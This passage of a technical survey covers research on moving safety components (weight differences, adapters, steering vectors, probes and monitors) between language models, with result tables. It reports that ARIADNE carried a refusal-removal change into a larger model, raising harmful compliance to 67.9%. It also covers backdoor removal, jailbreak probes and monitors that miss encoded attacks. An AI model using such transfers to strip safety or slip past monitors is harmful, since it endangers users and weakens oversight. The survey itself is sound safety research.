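Plain addition works entry by entry, so it can't move Small's difference to Large, whose layers are wider. Even when two models have the same shape, addition only works if the weights in each position have the same role. Suppose a separately trained version of the toy model has its two weights in the opposite order, with 0.2 for cooking questions and 0.3 for dangerous topics. Adding (+1.0, −0.1) gives 1.2 for cooking and 0.2 for danger, so the model refuses cooking questions and becomes slightly more likely to answer questions about dangerous topics. The developer has to swap the two numbers in the difference before adding it.

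Real networks have this problem because the order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary. If P is a matrix that reorders the units of layer l, the developer can replace the layer's weights W_l with P·W_l and the next layer's weights W_(l+1) with W_(l+1)·Pᵀ. The two changes cancel, so the network computes what it did before. Two networks trained from different random starting points can therefore learn similar units but have them in different positions within a layer.

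*Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues, 2025) introduces TransFusion, a method that looks for the reordering of units that brings the old base model as close as possible to the new one. It then applies that reordering to the weight difference and adds the result to the new model. TransFusion needs only the weights, not data. For ordinary layers, it pairs units whose weights are similar. Finding the best order for all layers at once is computationally intractable, so it adjusts one layer at a time and repeats until the orders stop changing.

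Attention layers need more care because they consist of several parallel heads, and mixing units from different heads would change what the layer computes. TransFusion first pairs whole heads by comparing their singular values, which stay the same when a matrix's rows and columns are reordered. It then reorders units only within each pair of heads.

Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, argue that reordering isn't flexible enough, because two networks may express the same feature as different mixtures of units. Their method, BiCo, starts from how a weight difference arises. In plain gradient descent, each training step changes a layer's weights by the product of two vectors: the activation x that entered the layer, and the gradient g, which describes how the layer's output should have changed to reduce the error. With learning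 rate η, the whole difference is

τ = −Σ η gᵀx, summed over the training steps.

Inputs and outputs each have their own coordinates, so the difference needs translating on both sides. BiCo runs a few calibration examples through both base models, then finds the rotation R_in that best turns the old model's input activations into the new model's. It finds R_out from the gradients in the same way. The translated difference is

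τ_new = R_outᵀ · τ_old · R_in.

The rotations can also map between layers of different widths, which reordering can't do. The calibration examples need labels because computing a gradient requires a known right answer.

The main tests used image classifiers on eight tasks, including recognising traffic signs, handwritten digits and land types in satellite photographs. The two models in this comparison had the same architecture but different pretraining data.

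| Method | Average accuracy on eight image tasks |
|---|---|
| New base model, unchanged | 62.2% |
| Plain addition | 54.2% |
| TransFusion | 63.7% |
| BiCo, five labelled examples per class | 80.0% |
| Direct fine-tuning of the new model | 92.9% |

Plain addition made the model worse, as the toy example suggests, and reordering the units recovered that loss but added little. BiCo closed a little over half of the gap to direct fine-tuning. Son and colleagues also tried BiCo on language models, moving weight differences from T5-3B to the smaller T5-Large, but the tasks were again classification, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Average accuracy rose from 54.7% to 67.0% with 50 examples, but by only 5 points with 200. These experiments show that separately trained networks can share enough structure for a narrow skill to move between them. That is some encouragement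 for moving alignment, but none of the experiments tested it, or involved a model that writes answers or has to decide whether to refuse.

Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Rebasin to Functional Transfer Across Heterogeneous Transformers*, stop trying to translate the weights. Their method, ARIADNE, translates what the weights do:

1. Run the same calibration inputs through the old base model, the old tuned model and the new base model.
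2. In each block of layers, record how tuning changed the old model's activations.
3. Rotate that change into the new model's coordinates. Call the result D.
4. Find the change to one weight matrix in the corresponding block of the new model that best produces D.

The last step has an exact solution. If H contains the activations that enter the chosen matrix, the update is

ΔW = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹ HᵀD,

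where I is the identity matrix and λ keeps the update small in directions that the calibration inputs barely cover. The old and new models can differ in both width and depth, and the default version needs neither labels nor gradients. On the eight image tasks, moving from a smaller vision model to a larger one, ARIADNE raised average accuracy from 73.9% to 84.5%, with direct fine-tuning at 94.6%. Building the update took under a minute.

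In the same test, BiCo gained only 3 points and took half an hour. Its developers had reported a gain of about 10 points with the same two architectures and pretraining data. (Their table lists a gain of 12.9 points, but it uses an average of 70.3% for the unchanged model, whose eight scores actually average 73.0%.) The teams calibrated BiCo differently, so it is hard to know how well it would work for someone else.

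ARIADNE's tests on language models come closer to alignment. Moving the effect of instruction tuning between Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters worked nearly as well as tuning the target model directly, in both directions. The 1.5B base model's average on IFEval rose from 25.4% to 43.5%, compared with 43.8% for the directly tuned version. The 0.5B model's average rose from 19.5% to 30.6%, compared with 31.9%. The effect of mathematical training transferred much less well. The 3B and 0.5B models each gained about one point on GSM8K from the weight difference of a 1.5B mathematics model.

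The paper describes one further experiment as a test of safety alignment, but the change it transferred removed safety behavior. Rinaldi and colleagues took a 0.5B chat model that had been modified to remove its refusals and transferred that change to the ordinary 1.5B chat model. The share of harmful HarmBench requests that the larger model did not refuse rose from 27.9% to 67.9%, and its accuracy on a science test fell by less than 3 points. Transferring such a change from the 1.5B model to the 0.5B model raised the smaller model's share from 54.2% to 67.5%.

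So a change that governs refusals can move between models of different sizes. Installing refusals may be harder than removing them, because the model must learn which requests to refuse instead of treating them all alike. Rinaldi and colleagues didn't try installing them. They also moved changes only within one family of vision models and one family of language models, so their work provides no evidence that the company could move Small's alignment to Other. The method does give anyone who has made one unsafe open model an easy way to make more.

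### SafeGene

*SafeGene* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) addresses an easier kind of reuse, in which the base model stays the same and developers keep fine-tuning it for new purposes. This is the company's problem with Support. SafeGene compares two copies of one model to try to isolate the part of the alignment difference that matters for safety, rather than moving the whole difference, as would be done with Small's.

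The developer starts with an aligned model and makes a slightly damaged copy that is somewhat less safe. The developer then attaches an adapter to every layer of the copy and trains only the adapter. On harmful prompts, the adapter learns to make the copy give safe answers and match the aligned model's next-token probabilities. On harmless prompts, the training targets are ordinary answers, so that the adapter changes the copy's behavior as little as possible. The adapter should learn mainly safety, because that is the main difference between the two models.

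Next, the developer discards the adapter's weights in layers that seem unhelpful. SafeGene scores each layer by taking the average size of its activations on harmful prompts and subtracting a multiple of their average size on harmless ones. A high score means the layer responds more strongly to harmful prompts. Wang and colleagues got the best results on Qwen2.5-7B by keeping about 70% of the layers. When they kept that many layers, choosing them by score left the model safer than choosing them at random.

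To repair a fine-tuned model, the developer adds the stored adapter with one adjustable number per layer:

W_l(repaired) = W_l(fine-tuned) + α_l · ΔW_l.

Here ΔW_l is the adapter's change to layer l, which stays fixed, and α_l sets its strength. Every α_l starts at 1 and is adjusted in a short training run on a few safety examples. One penalty discourages values far from 1, and another pushes unneeded ones towards 0. This step trains a few dozen numbers at most, compared with millions for an ordinary adapter.

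The team built one adapter for each of five chat models. They fine-tuned four versions of each model, one per task, and used that model's adapter to repair all four. The tasks were sorting news by topic, judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether one sentence implies another, and answering yes-or-no questions. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over the four tasks and three sets of harmful prompts.

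| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | With SafeGene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7% | 42.9% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 51.0% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.6% | 41.9% | 32.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | 23.1% | 23.7% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 40.2% | 35.8% |
| Average | 32.2% | 39.9% | 28.4% |

On average, SafeGene cut the attack success rate by 11.5 points from the fine-tuned level, and accuracy on the four tasks stayed at about 90%. The reduction was much smaller on Llama-3-8B, at 2.8 to 7.7 points depending on the task. Fine-tuning had done less damage to Llama's safety, so there was less to repair, but that can't fully explain the difference, because GLM-4-9B had lost almost no safety and still improved by nearly 12 points.

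Adjusting the α_l values made little difference. On one set of harmful prompts, the success rate averaged 49.6% for the four fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Adding the stored adapter with every α_l left at 1 lowered it to about 36%, and adjusting the values lowered it to 34.6%. Most of the benefit therefore came from adding the adapter unchanged, which is what a developer would want from a reusable component. SafeGene also did better on Qwen2.5-7B than three existing methods for protecting or repairing a fine-tuned model, although Wang and colleagues ran those methods with default settings.

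The absolute rates are less reliable than the direction of change. A 7-billion-parameter safety classifier judged the answers in the table, and its average attack success rate for the fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B was 43%. When Qwen3.5-Flash judged a sample of 2,400 answers from those models, it counted 80 successful attacks, or about 3%. With SafeGene, that count fell to 11. Both judges found that SafeGene improved safety, but their estimates of how unsafe the models were without it differ by more than a factor of ten.

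The results also don't include a test of over-refusal. Accuracy on the four tasks is poor evidence of whether a model over-refuses, because it can keep sorting news articles correctly while refusing innocent questions about medicines. All the attacks were single text prompts. The fine-tuning tasks were also narrower than customer service, where the model has to write whole replies to strangers.

Wang and colleagues say that SafeGene is reusable within an "architecture-compatible model family". This could mislead readers, because Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B each needed their own adapter. A family here is in effect one model and the versions that developers fine-tune from it. The company could build a SafeGene adapter for Small and use it on any version of Small, including Support and next year's Support, but it would have to build separate adapters for Large and Other. It might try Small's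 adapter on a successor to Small, as Lin and colleagues did with whole differences, but the SafeGene experiments don't cover a change of base model.

This is still one of the more practical ways to repair Support. The company doesn't need the data that Small's developer used for alignment, because the aligned model serves as the teacher. Wang and colleagues used 3,000 safety examples to build each adapter.

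### Apple's rule for adapters

Apple has faced the problem of changing base models in a commercial product. It let app developers train their own adapters for the language model built into its devices. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, each version of the training toolkit contains model files for a particular range of operating-system versions, and developers must train a separate adapter for each toolkit version. Each adapter takes up about 160 MB, and Apple advises developers to keep their adapters on a server so that each device downloads only the compatible one.

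Apple also tells developers to set up a standard evaluation that they can repeat for every model version, and to test each adapter for safety. It warns that adapters are unsuitable for some apps because they need to be retrained after system updates.

The last version of the toolkit doesn't work with version 27 or later of Apple's operating systems. When a developer asked for an update in a forum thread on Apple's *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a reply that appears to come from Apple staff said the company had stopped supporting adapters as of version 27. Apple had suggested using an adapter to make the model follow a specific policy. Developers who did this now have to enforce the policy another way on newer versions of the operating systems, for instance by writing it into the prompt.

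## Can directions inside one model steer or monitor another?

Developers add steering vectors to a model's activations, while probes read the activations without changing them. Each vector or probe is a list of a few thousand numbers for one layer, which makes it much smaller than a weight difference. If one works in Small, the company would like to reuse it in Large and Other. It can't do this with Rented, which returns only text.

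### Fitting a map between two models

A steering vector usually comes from a subtraction. The developer runs two groups of texts through the model, one with some property and one without it, and compares the average activations at one layer:

v = (average for texts with the property) − (average for texts without it).

Adding αv to the activations while the model writes pushes it towards the property, and α sets how hard.

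The numbers in v are meaningful only in the model they came from. To translate them for another model, the developer runs the same texts through both models, records each model's activation for each text, and fits a map from one model's activations to the other's. The texts need no labels. Since the two models may tokenize a text differently, the developer usually takes one activation per text from each model, for example at the last token.

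Suppose that activations had only two numbers.

| Text | Activation in Small | Activation in Other |
|---|---|---|
| Weather report | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Bread recipe | (1, 0) | (1, 2) |
| Question about poisoning a dog | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |

The affine map (x₁, x₂) → (1 + x₂, 2x₁ + x₂) fits all three texts. An affine map is a linear map plus a constant shift, which here is (1, 0).

If Small's safety vector is (0, 2), the map turns it into (2, 2) for Other. The constant shift cancels because a steering vector is a difference between activations. Copying (0, 2) into Other unchanged would be a mistake because, in Other, that is the direction from the weather report to the bread recipe.

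Translating a probe from Small to Other requires using the map in reverse. Suppose Small's probe flags a text when x₂ − 0.5 is positive. In Other, the first number is y₁ = 1 + x₂, so the translated probe flags a text when y₁ − 1.5 is positive. It scores the poisoning question 0.5 and the other two texts −0.5.

Real activations have thousands of numbers, and no linear map fits them exactly over a large collection of texts. The developer puts Small's activations in a matrix X, with one row per text, and Other's in a matrix Y. The best map is the matrix C that minimises ‖XC − Y‖², and the translated vector is vC. The two models can have different widths, so this also works for Large. (BiCo fits similar maps but uses them to translate a change in weights.)

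Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give a reason to expect such simple maps to exist. In its last step, a language model multiplies its final activation h by a matrix Λ to get the logits. Suppose a second model, with final activation h* and matrix Λ*, produces the same logits for every text. Then

Λ*h* = Λh.

If the columns of Λ* are linearly independent, Λ* has a left inverse Λ*⁺, and multiplying both sides of Λ*h* = Λh by Λ*⁺ gives h* = Λ*⁺Λh. The same matrix, Λ*⁺Λ, therefore translates every final activation h into h*. Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version for models whose outputs nearly agree.

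But Small and Other give different outputs, and developers often steer at middle layers, where Lee and Kondor say the relationship may not be affine. Only experiments can show whether the maps are good enough at those layers.

### Honesty and fairness vectors from smaller models

In *ConTrans*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2024) moved vectors from 7-billion-parameter chat models to base models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. To make an honesty vector, they told the model before each question to pretend to be honest or dishonest, then took the difference between the average activations under the two instructions. They made a fairness vector from toxic and non-toxic statements in ToxiGen, a dataset of text about different groups of people. For comparison, they made native vectors from chat models of the same size as the target.

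The table shows accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions (higher is better) and the share of toxic answers to ToxiGen prompts (lower is better).

| Target base model | TruthfulQA, no vector | Native vector | 7B vector | Toxic answers, no vector | Native vector | 7B vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 17.9% | 35.9% | 36.5% | 91.8% | 22.5% | 34.1% |
| Code Llama 13B | 17.3% | 33.2% | 32.9% | 79.2% | 25.2% | 45.2% |
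| LLaMA 13B | 19.0% | 23.3% | 30.8% | 88.7% | 15.5% | 44.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 22.1% | 28.0% | 33.9% | 90.6% | 33.3% | 39.9% |
| Code Llama 70B | 19.6% | 26.2% | 33.4% | 88.8% | 91.3% | 52.0% |

For honesty, the borrowed vectors did as well as the native ones or better. But the models still chose a false answer about two-thirds of the time. Dong and colleagues also made the vectors from TruthfulQA's own questions, without the answers, which may have improved the results. For toxicity, the native vector was better on four of the five targets. The exception was Code Llama 70B, whose native vector came from a chat model that gave toxic answers 93% of the time, largely because it repeated toxic prompts word for word.

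The fairness vector did little damage to the models' general language ability. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 13.6 to 14.7 for Llama 2 13B and didn't change for Llama 2 70B. Perplexity is a weak test of ability, since a model could get worse at arithmetic without its perplexity on web text changing much. A large enough strength α removed toxic answers altogether but made the output incoherent, so α has to be tuned for each target.

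Vectors from other model families helped less. LLaMA-7B scored 17.6% on TruthfulQA with no vector, between 25.1% and 30.2% with vectors from three chat models built on Llama 2, 23.4% with one from Gemma and 21.4% with one from Mistral. The Mistral chat model itself scored higher on the test than two of the three Llama 2 models, so poor performance by the source model doesn't explain why its vector helped less. Dong and colleagues think the difference comes from how much text each model was pretrained on.

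Dong and colleagues also transferred emotion vectors among five Pythia models, which share an architecture and training data but differ in size. Transferring vectors to or from the two smallest models, with 14 and 70 million parameters, didn't help, and those models' own activations didn't separate the emotions. They infer that a transferred vector pushes the target model along a direction it already has rather than creating a new one. If so, the company could use one to make Other more honest but not to teach it an unfamiliar rule from the schools policy. The method also transfers only one concept at a time, and they leave open whether several vectors can be added together.

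### Moving refusals

*Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer, Nathawani et al., ICML 2025) moved steering vectors among Llama, Qwen and Gemma models for two safety tasks, refusing harmful prompts and removing backdoors (hidden triggers that set off bad behaviour). The paper reports that vectors from smaller models changed larger ones predictably. It also proposes a harder test, in which fine-tuning ties useful knowledge to a backdoor and the developer has to remove the backdoor without losing the knowledge.

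One proposal for models like Small and Support is a "lightweight safety switch", an autoencoder (a small neural network) that translates activations between a base model and its fine-tuned version. A developer could turn it on or off to switch between the two models' behaviour. On Support, it might also switch off the effects of the customer-service training.

A plain steering vector gives every activation the same push, whether the request is dangerous or harmless. Wang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Command-V*, moved a more selective component, an adapter that reads an activation h and computes a change suited to it:

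Δ(h) = W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b).

W₁, W₂ and b are small sets of trained weights. To use an adapter made for a donor model in a recipient, Command-V does the following at each matched layer:

1. Convert the recipient's activation into the donor's coordinates.
2. Compute the change that the adapter would make there.
3. Convert the change back and add it to the recipient's activation.

Wang and colleagues matched layers by relative depth, so layer 14 of a 28-layer model corresponded to layer 16 of a 32-layer one. They fitted the maps between models on 1,030 ordinary prompts, such as a request for help inviting friends to a book club. Once they had the activations, computing all the maps between two models took about six seconds on a laptop.

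They trained refusal adapters for the chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised requests. They then swapped the adapters between the models and tested them on 2,000 harmful and 221 harmless prompts from the same collection.

| Target | Adapter | Attack success rate | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 36.9% | 1.4% |
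| Llama 3.1 8B | Its own | 28.6% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | From the 3B model | 20.4% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 31.3% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Its own | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | From the 8B model | 16.4% | 14.5% |

The 8B model was safer with the borrowed adapter than with its own, but training had gone worse on the 8B model, so this doesn't show that borrowing is better. At its best point during training, the 8B model's own adapter reached 21.1%, nearly the same as the borrowed one. On the 3B model, the borrowed adapter was worse than the model's own on both measures. Both targets refused more harmless prompts with a borrowed adapter, although 4.5% on the 8B model is only ten prompts.

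In the abstract of the 2025 version, Wang and colleagues said that Command-V "matches or exceeds" direct fine-tuning. In the version published at ICLR in 2026, they say only that it "matches" fine-tuning. Even this weaker claim is generous for refusals, given the results on harmless prompts.

Wang and colleagues also found that a moved adapter sometimes damages the recipient model. Some models, particularly smaller ones, began to produce incoherent text. In a separate test that moved step-by-step reasoning, some recipients stopped using the requested answer format or replied in a different language from the prompt. Stronger refusals also transferred less well between models with different architectures, and the researchers can't yet predict which pairs will work. The company would be more likely to succeed in moving a refusal adapter from Small to Large than from Small to Other.

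### A vector moved without a map

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, build a safety vector into a model's weights, so that it needs no extra step when the model runs. They call the method rank-one safety injection. They subtract the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones, using 50 pairs, and scale the result to length 1. Call this vector s. They then change each matrix W that writes to the model's main stream of activations:

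W_new = W + α s w̄ᵀ,

where w̄ is the average of the rows of W. When input z reaches the matrix, the output gains an extra α(w̄ · z) in the direction of s. For a typical input, this moves the activation towards the region where the model refuses.

Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B have activations of the same width, so Abu Shairah and colleagues could swap the two models' vectors directly. The table shows attack success rates on three sets of harmful prompts and accuracy on MMLU.

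| Model | Vector | DAN | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 32.3% | 7.2% | 81.2% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Its own | 5.0% | 1.6% | 43.9% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | From the 32B model | 5.0% | 0.9% | 34.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 42.0% | 18.4% | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Its own | 21.7% | 12.2% | 72.6% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | From the 14B model | 28.7% | 12.5% | 76.9% | 81.6% |

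The 14B model was at least as safe with the larger model's vector as with its own. Abu Shairah and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have learned a clearer representation of safety. Most abilities changed very little. The largest loss was on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, where the 14B model fell from 88.0% to 85.9%, but its own vector caused a similar drop.

The larger model's vector worked on the 14B model without a map between them, which is surprising. The two models may be more similar than their names and widths suggest. Alternatively, adding almost any vector of this size might disrupt harmful answers. The comparison did not include a random vector, so it can't rule this out, although the steady ability scores make it less likely. The comparison also left out harmless requests. The 14B model complied with 99.4% of these with its own vector, but the larger model's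 vector had a stronger effect and may have caused more refusals.

Another of their experiments is useful for Support, although it doesn't involve two different models. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusal rate on harmful requests from 99.8% to 82.7%. Injecting a safety vector after fine-tuning raised the rate only to 85.5%, but injecting it before fine-tuning kept the rate at 98.6%. The company could therefore inject a safety vector into Small before making next year's Support from it, instead of injecting one into Support later.

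### Reusing labelled concepts

A developer who wants to steer or monitor something new normally needs examples of it. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this by labelling one model's internal features and reusing the labels for other models. They start from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable idea. Training an autoencoder and labelling its features for every new model takes a lot of resources, which Puri and colleagues call a "transparency tax".

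The Concept Atlas is a labelled collection of about 16,000 or 65,000 features from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. An automated method produced most of the labels. To connect another model, the researchers run 500,000 texts through both models and record each feature's strongest activation in each text. They then fit a map that can only rotate or reflect the activations. This map did better than the four alternatives they tried, including ordinary linear regression.

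To look for a concept, the developer gives the relevant Atlas features a value of 1 and all the others 0, then sends this list through the map. For "chess-related terminology", the best match in one Llama model was a unit that responds strongly to commentary on chess games. The developer can also use the translated list as a steering vector. Puri and colleagues used several features about secrets and deception to shift Llama's writing towards that theme.

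They estimate that the method cuts the cost of interpreting a new model by a factor of 10 to 100. But a wrong label in the Atlas would be wrong for every model connected to it. Knowing a feature's topic is also not enough for safety monitoring, because a feature labelled "deception" might activate on a spy novel but not when the model misleads a user about what it has done.

### Monitors that transfer and monitors that don't

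Lee and Kondor trained eleven probes on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, moved them to other models using unlabelled texts, and tested how well they still worked. Their map covers only the activation directions that at least one of the probes reads. The scores below are AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The last column is a control using a network with random weights.

| Probe | Qwen-7B (source) | Qwen-3B | Qwen-Coder-7B | Mistral-7B | Untrained network |
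|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.967 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.971 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.836 | 0.867 | 0.820 | 0.512 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.772 | 0.793 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.838 | 0.669 | 0.522 |

For toxicity and sentiment, the transferred probes matched or outperformed new ones trained on 500 labelled examples from the target. The exception was the jailbreaking probe, which was nearly perfect on the source model, considerably worse on a coding model from the same family, and poor on Mistral. The control also shows that some of the success with harmful content depends little on what the target has learned, since even an untrained network preserves some information about the words in its input.

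Lee and Kondor then used the moved probes to pick one of eight answers that the target model wrote to each of 461 prompts. The share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer fell from 39.5% to 19.8% for Qwen-3B and from 73.8% to 58.4% for Mistral, while 5% to 6% of the answers chosen for harmless prompts were refusals. This improvement required no labels from the target, but Mistral still gave harmful answers to more than half of the harmful prompts.

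Because the map covers only what the probes read, a developer can tell from it when a new concept lies mostly outside its range. A map of the whole activation gives no such warning. On Mistral, a probe for privacy violations scored 0.929 with the whole-activation map and 0.677 with the restricted map. Lee and Kondor count cases like this as "silent failures" of the whole-activation map, because nothing showed in advance that the probe would work. The name is misleading, since the probe did work. Developers need a warning that identifies the probes that will fail, and the restricted map's warning is a crude substitute because it would also have ruled out this probe.

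Detectors of unfaithful reasoning transferred far less well. Reasoning is unfaithful when the steps a model writes down aren't the ones that produced its answer. In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on some models and applied them to others. The detectors scored 0.58 to 0.66 when moved within a model family and 0.54 to 0.62 when moved between open models from different families, not much better than guessing. Training on three or four models together raised the score to 0.65 and narrowed the gap to familiar models from 0.18 to 0.14, which implies a score of only about 0.79 on familiar models.

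Part of the problem arises even within a single model. Mohammad and colleagues measured how often detectors changed their verdicts and found that over 80% of the instability came from the random seed. Their own detector, SIFT, reads how activations change across layers and steps, and training made it less sensitive to changes that shouldn't matter. But combining four ordinary detectors trained with different seeds did almost as well, and SIFT abstained on 51% of the reasoning it was given.

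One likely reason for the difference is that toxicity is a property of the text, so the correct label is the same whichever model reads it, whereas faithfulness depends on how a particular model reached its answer. The same written steps could be faithful when Small produces them and unfaithful when Other does, so running shared texts through both models provides little information about how to map faithfulness from one to the other.

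In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) apply the same procedure to each model instead of reusing one vector. They want to detect emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from narrow fine-tuning, during training. For each model, they use the same contrasting instructions to make seven directions for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. At regular points in training, they run 115 neutral prompts through the model and measure how far its average activation has moved along each direction. A small statistical model then predicts the rate of misaligned answers from these seven measurements.

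Researchers built monitors for a Llama, a Mistral, a Qwen and a Gemma model, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and tested them on three held-out fine-tuning datasets. The monitors missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the safe ones, with an AUROC of 0.989. In 20 of 24 dangerous training runs, the warning came before or as the model's answers became dangerous.

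This is strong evidence that the procedure works on several architectures, but each model had its own directions and its own statistical model. A single monitor for all four would have had trouble because dangerous fine-tuning looked different across them. In Llama and Gemma, harmless and dangerous fine-tuning moved the activations in nearly the same main direction, and distance was the better sign of danger, while in Mistral and Qwen the two kinds of fine-tuning differed in direction too. Nghiem and colleagues also saw the signal in two 14B models and when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter, but they warn that reliable use may require recalibration. Calibration for each original model took twelve fine-tuning runs, most on data meant to cause harm, and another model had to judge the answers at 156 checkpoints.

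### What a good fit leaves open

A map can perfectly match the texts it was fitted on and still be useless. In two dimensions, an affine map can match any three texts whose activations in the first model don't lie on a line, even if the two models have nothing in common. The same can happen in Command-V, which fits its maps on 1,030 prompts, fewer than the 3,072 or 4,096 numbers in each activation. A linear map can usually match that few prompts exactly, so the developer has to check it on new ones. Command-V's formula also discards any part of an activation at right angles to all 1,030 examples, so the borrowed adapter won't react to an unusual attack that shows up mainly in that part.

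Good results on new texts of the same kind are better evidence, but they don't show how the map will do on unusual inputs. Suppose a user writes the question about poisoning the dog in a simple code. Small can decode it and has its usual activation of (0, 1), while Other can decode only part of it and has (1, 1) instead of the (2, 1) that the map predicts. The translated probe gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and lets the question through, although the map was exact for all three texts in the table. The drop to 0.669 for jailbreaking on Mistral may be the same kind of failure. Command-V's results are more encouraging, because maps fitted on everyday prompts still gave some protection against disguised attacks, at least between two Llama models.

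Steering depends on more than the map, since the later layers also have to use the direction in the same way. Lee and Kondor prove that a map exists between models that behave alike, but the existence of a map doesn't imply that two models behave alike. Other might represent danger just as Small does, yet its later layers might make little use of that representation when producing an answer. Adding (2, 2) would then put the activation in the right place without producing a refusal. Before relying on a vector or probe from Small, the company would still have to collect some of the labels it had hoped to avoid, so that it could test Other on disguised requests, rare languages and harmless questions that sound dangerous.

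## Do shared components work on stronger models and agents?

Nearly all the experiments so far used single questions, and most used small open models. The company's next model may be stronger than any component the company owns, and it may carry out tasks with tools as well as answer questions.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied whether a weak model can supervise a strong one, as a stand-in for people supervising models smarter than themselves. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then fine-tuned a much larger base model on those labels, mistakes included. The large model usually did better than its supervisor, which they called weak-to-strong generalisation. They measured how much of the gap the large model recovered between its supervisor's score and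 the score it would get if trained on correct labels. If those scores are 60% and 90%, a large model that scores 75% has recovered half of the gap.

With a GPT-2-level supervisor, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks such as judging sentiment. An extra training term that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. GPT-4 recovered much less of the gap at predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer, which is a reward model's job and the task closest to alignment. Burns and colleagues suggest that the good results occur because a strong model already has the relevant concepts, so the weak labels only have to indicate which one the trainer wants. They warn that this may be artificially easy today, because pretraining text is full of human judgements.

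Later methods do far better in the laboratory. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model supervising a 4-billion-parameter one. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on chat preferences and recovered 0.23 of the gap, while the agents recovered 0.97. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also recovered 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, while their second-best recovered 0.75 in mathematics and made coding worse.

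The team then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which is within the noise. (Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues describe one that had recovered 0.78.) The team suspects it drew out the strong model's own preferences badly, and says the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets. A method that depends on such features has to be tested again on every new model.

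A stronger model can also gain more from what training changed in a weak model than from imitating the weak model outright. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved at mathematics through reinforcement learning and scored 51.3% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Their 7-billion-parameter student already scored 56.7%, and training it to imitate the small model lowered its score to about 50%. They then rewarded the student only for what reinforcement learning had changed in the small model, using as the reward the same difference that proxy-tuning adds to a target's logits. The student's score rose to 63.1%, and it does not need the small model after training. Raising a different student, Qwen3-1.7B, from 48.3% to 58.3% took about four hours on eight GPUs. Feng and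 colleagues tested only mathematics, so it isn't known whether a small model's refusals would carry over as well. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) provides some evidence for alignment in a broader sense. It used 3-billion-parameter chat models to improve models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, though some competing methods made them worse.

A corrector carries the same risk as imitation, because the user gets the corrector's words instead of the stronger model's. MetaAligner's smaller gains on larger models are consistent with this, although those models also had less room to improve.

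### When checking is easier than answering

A weak component could still be useful to a strong model if recognising a bad answer takes less ability than writing a good one. Whether it does depends on the task, as *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains. If a question has exactly one right answer, anyone who can find it can check a proposed answer by comparing the two. But checking can be harder than answering when there are many right answers. For example, it is easy to draw two networks that differ, such as by giving one an extra line, but it can be hard to tell whether two given networks are the same one drawn differently.

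Mathematics is one of the areas where checking works better. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three leading models wrote solutions to difficult open-ended problems and then checked their own steps. They judged steps correctly more often than they wrote correct ones. But *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that stronger models' errors are harder to catch. GPT-4o and the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B were about equally useful as checkers on easy problems, and they were also close on hard ones, where neither helped much.

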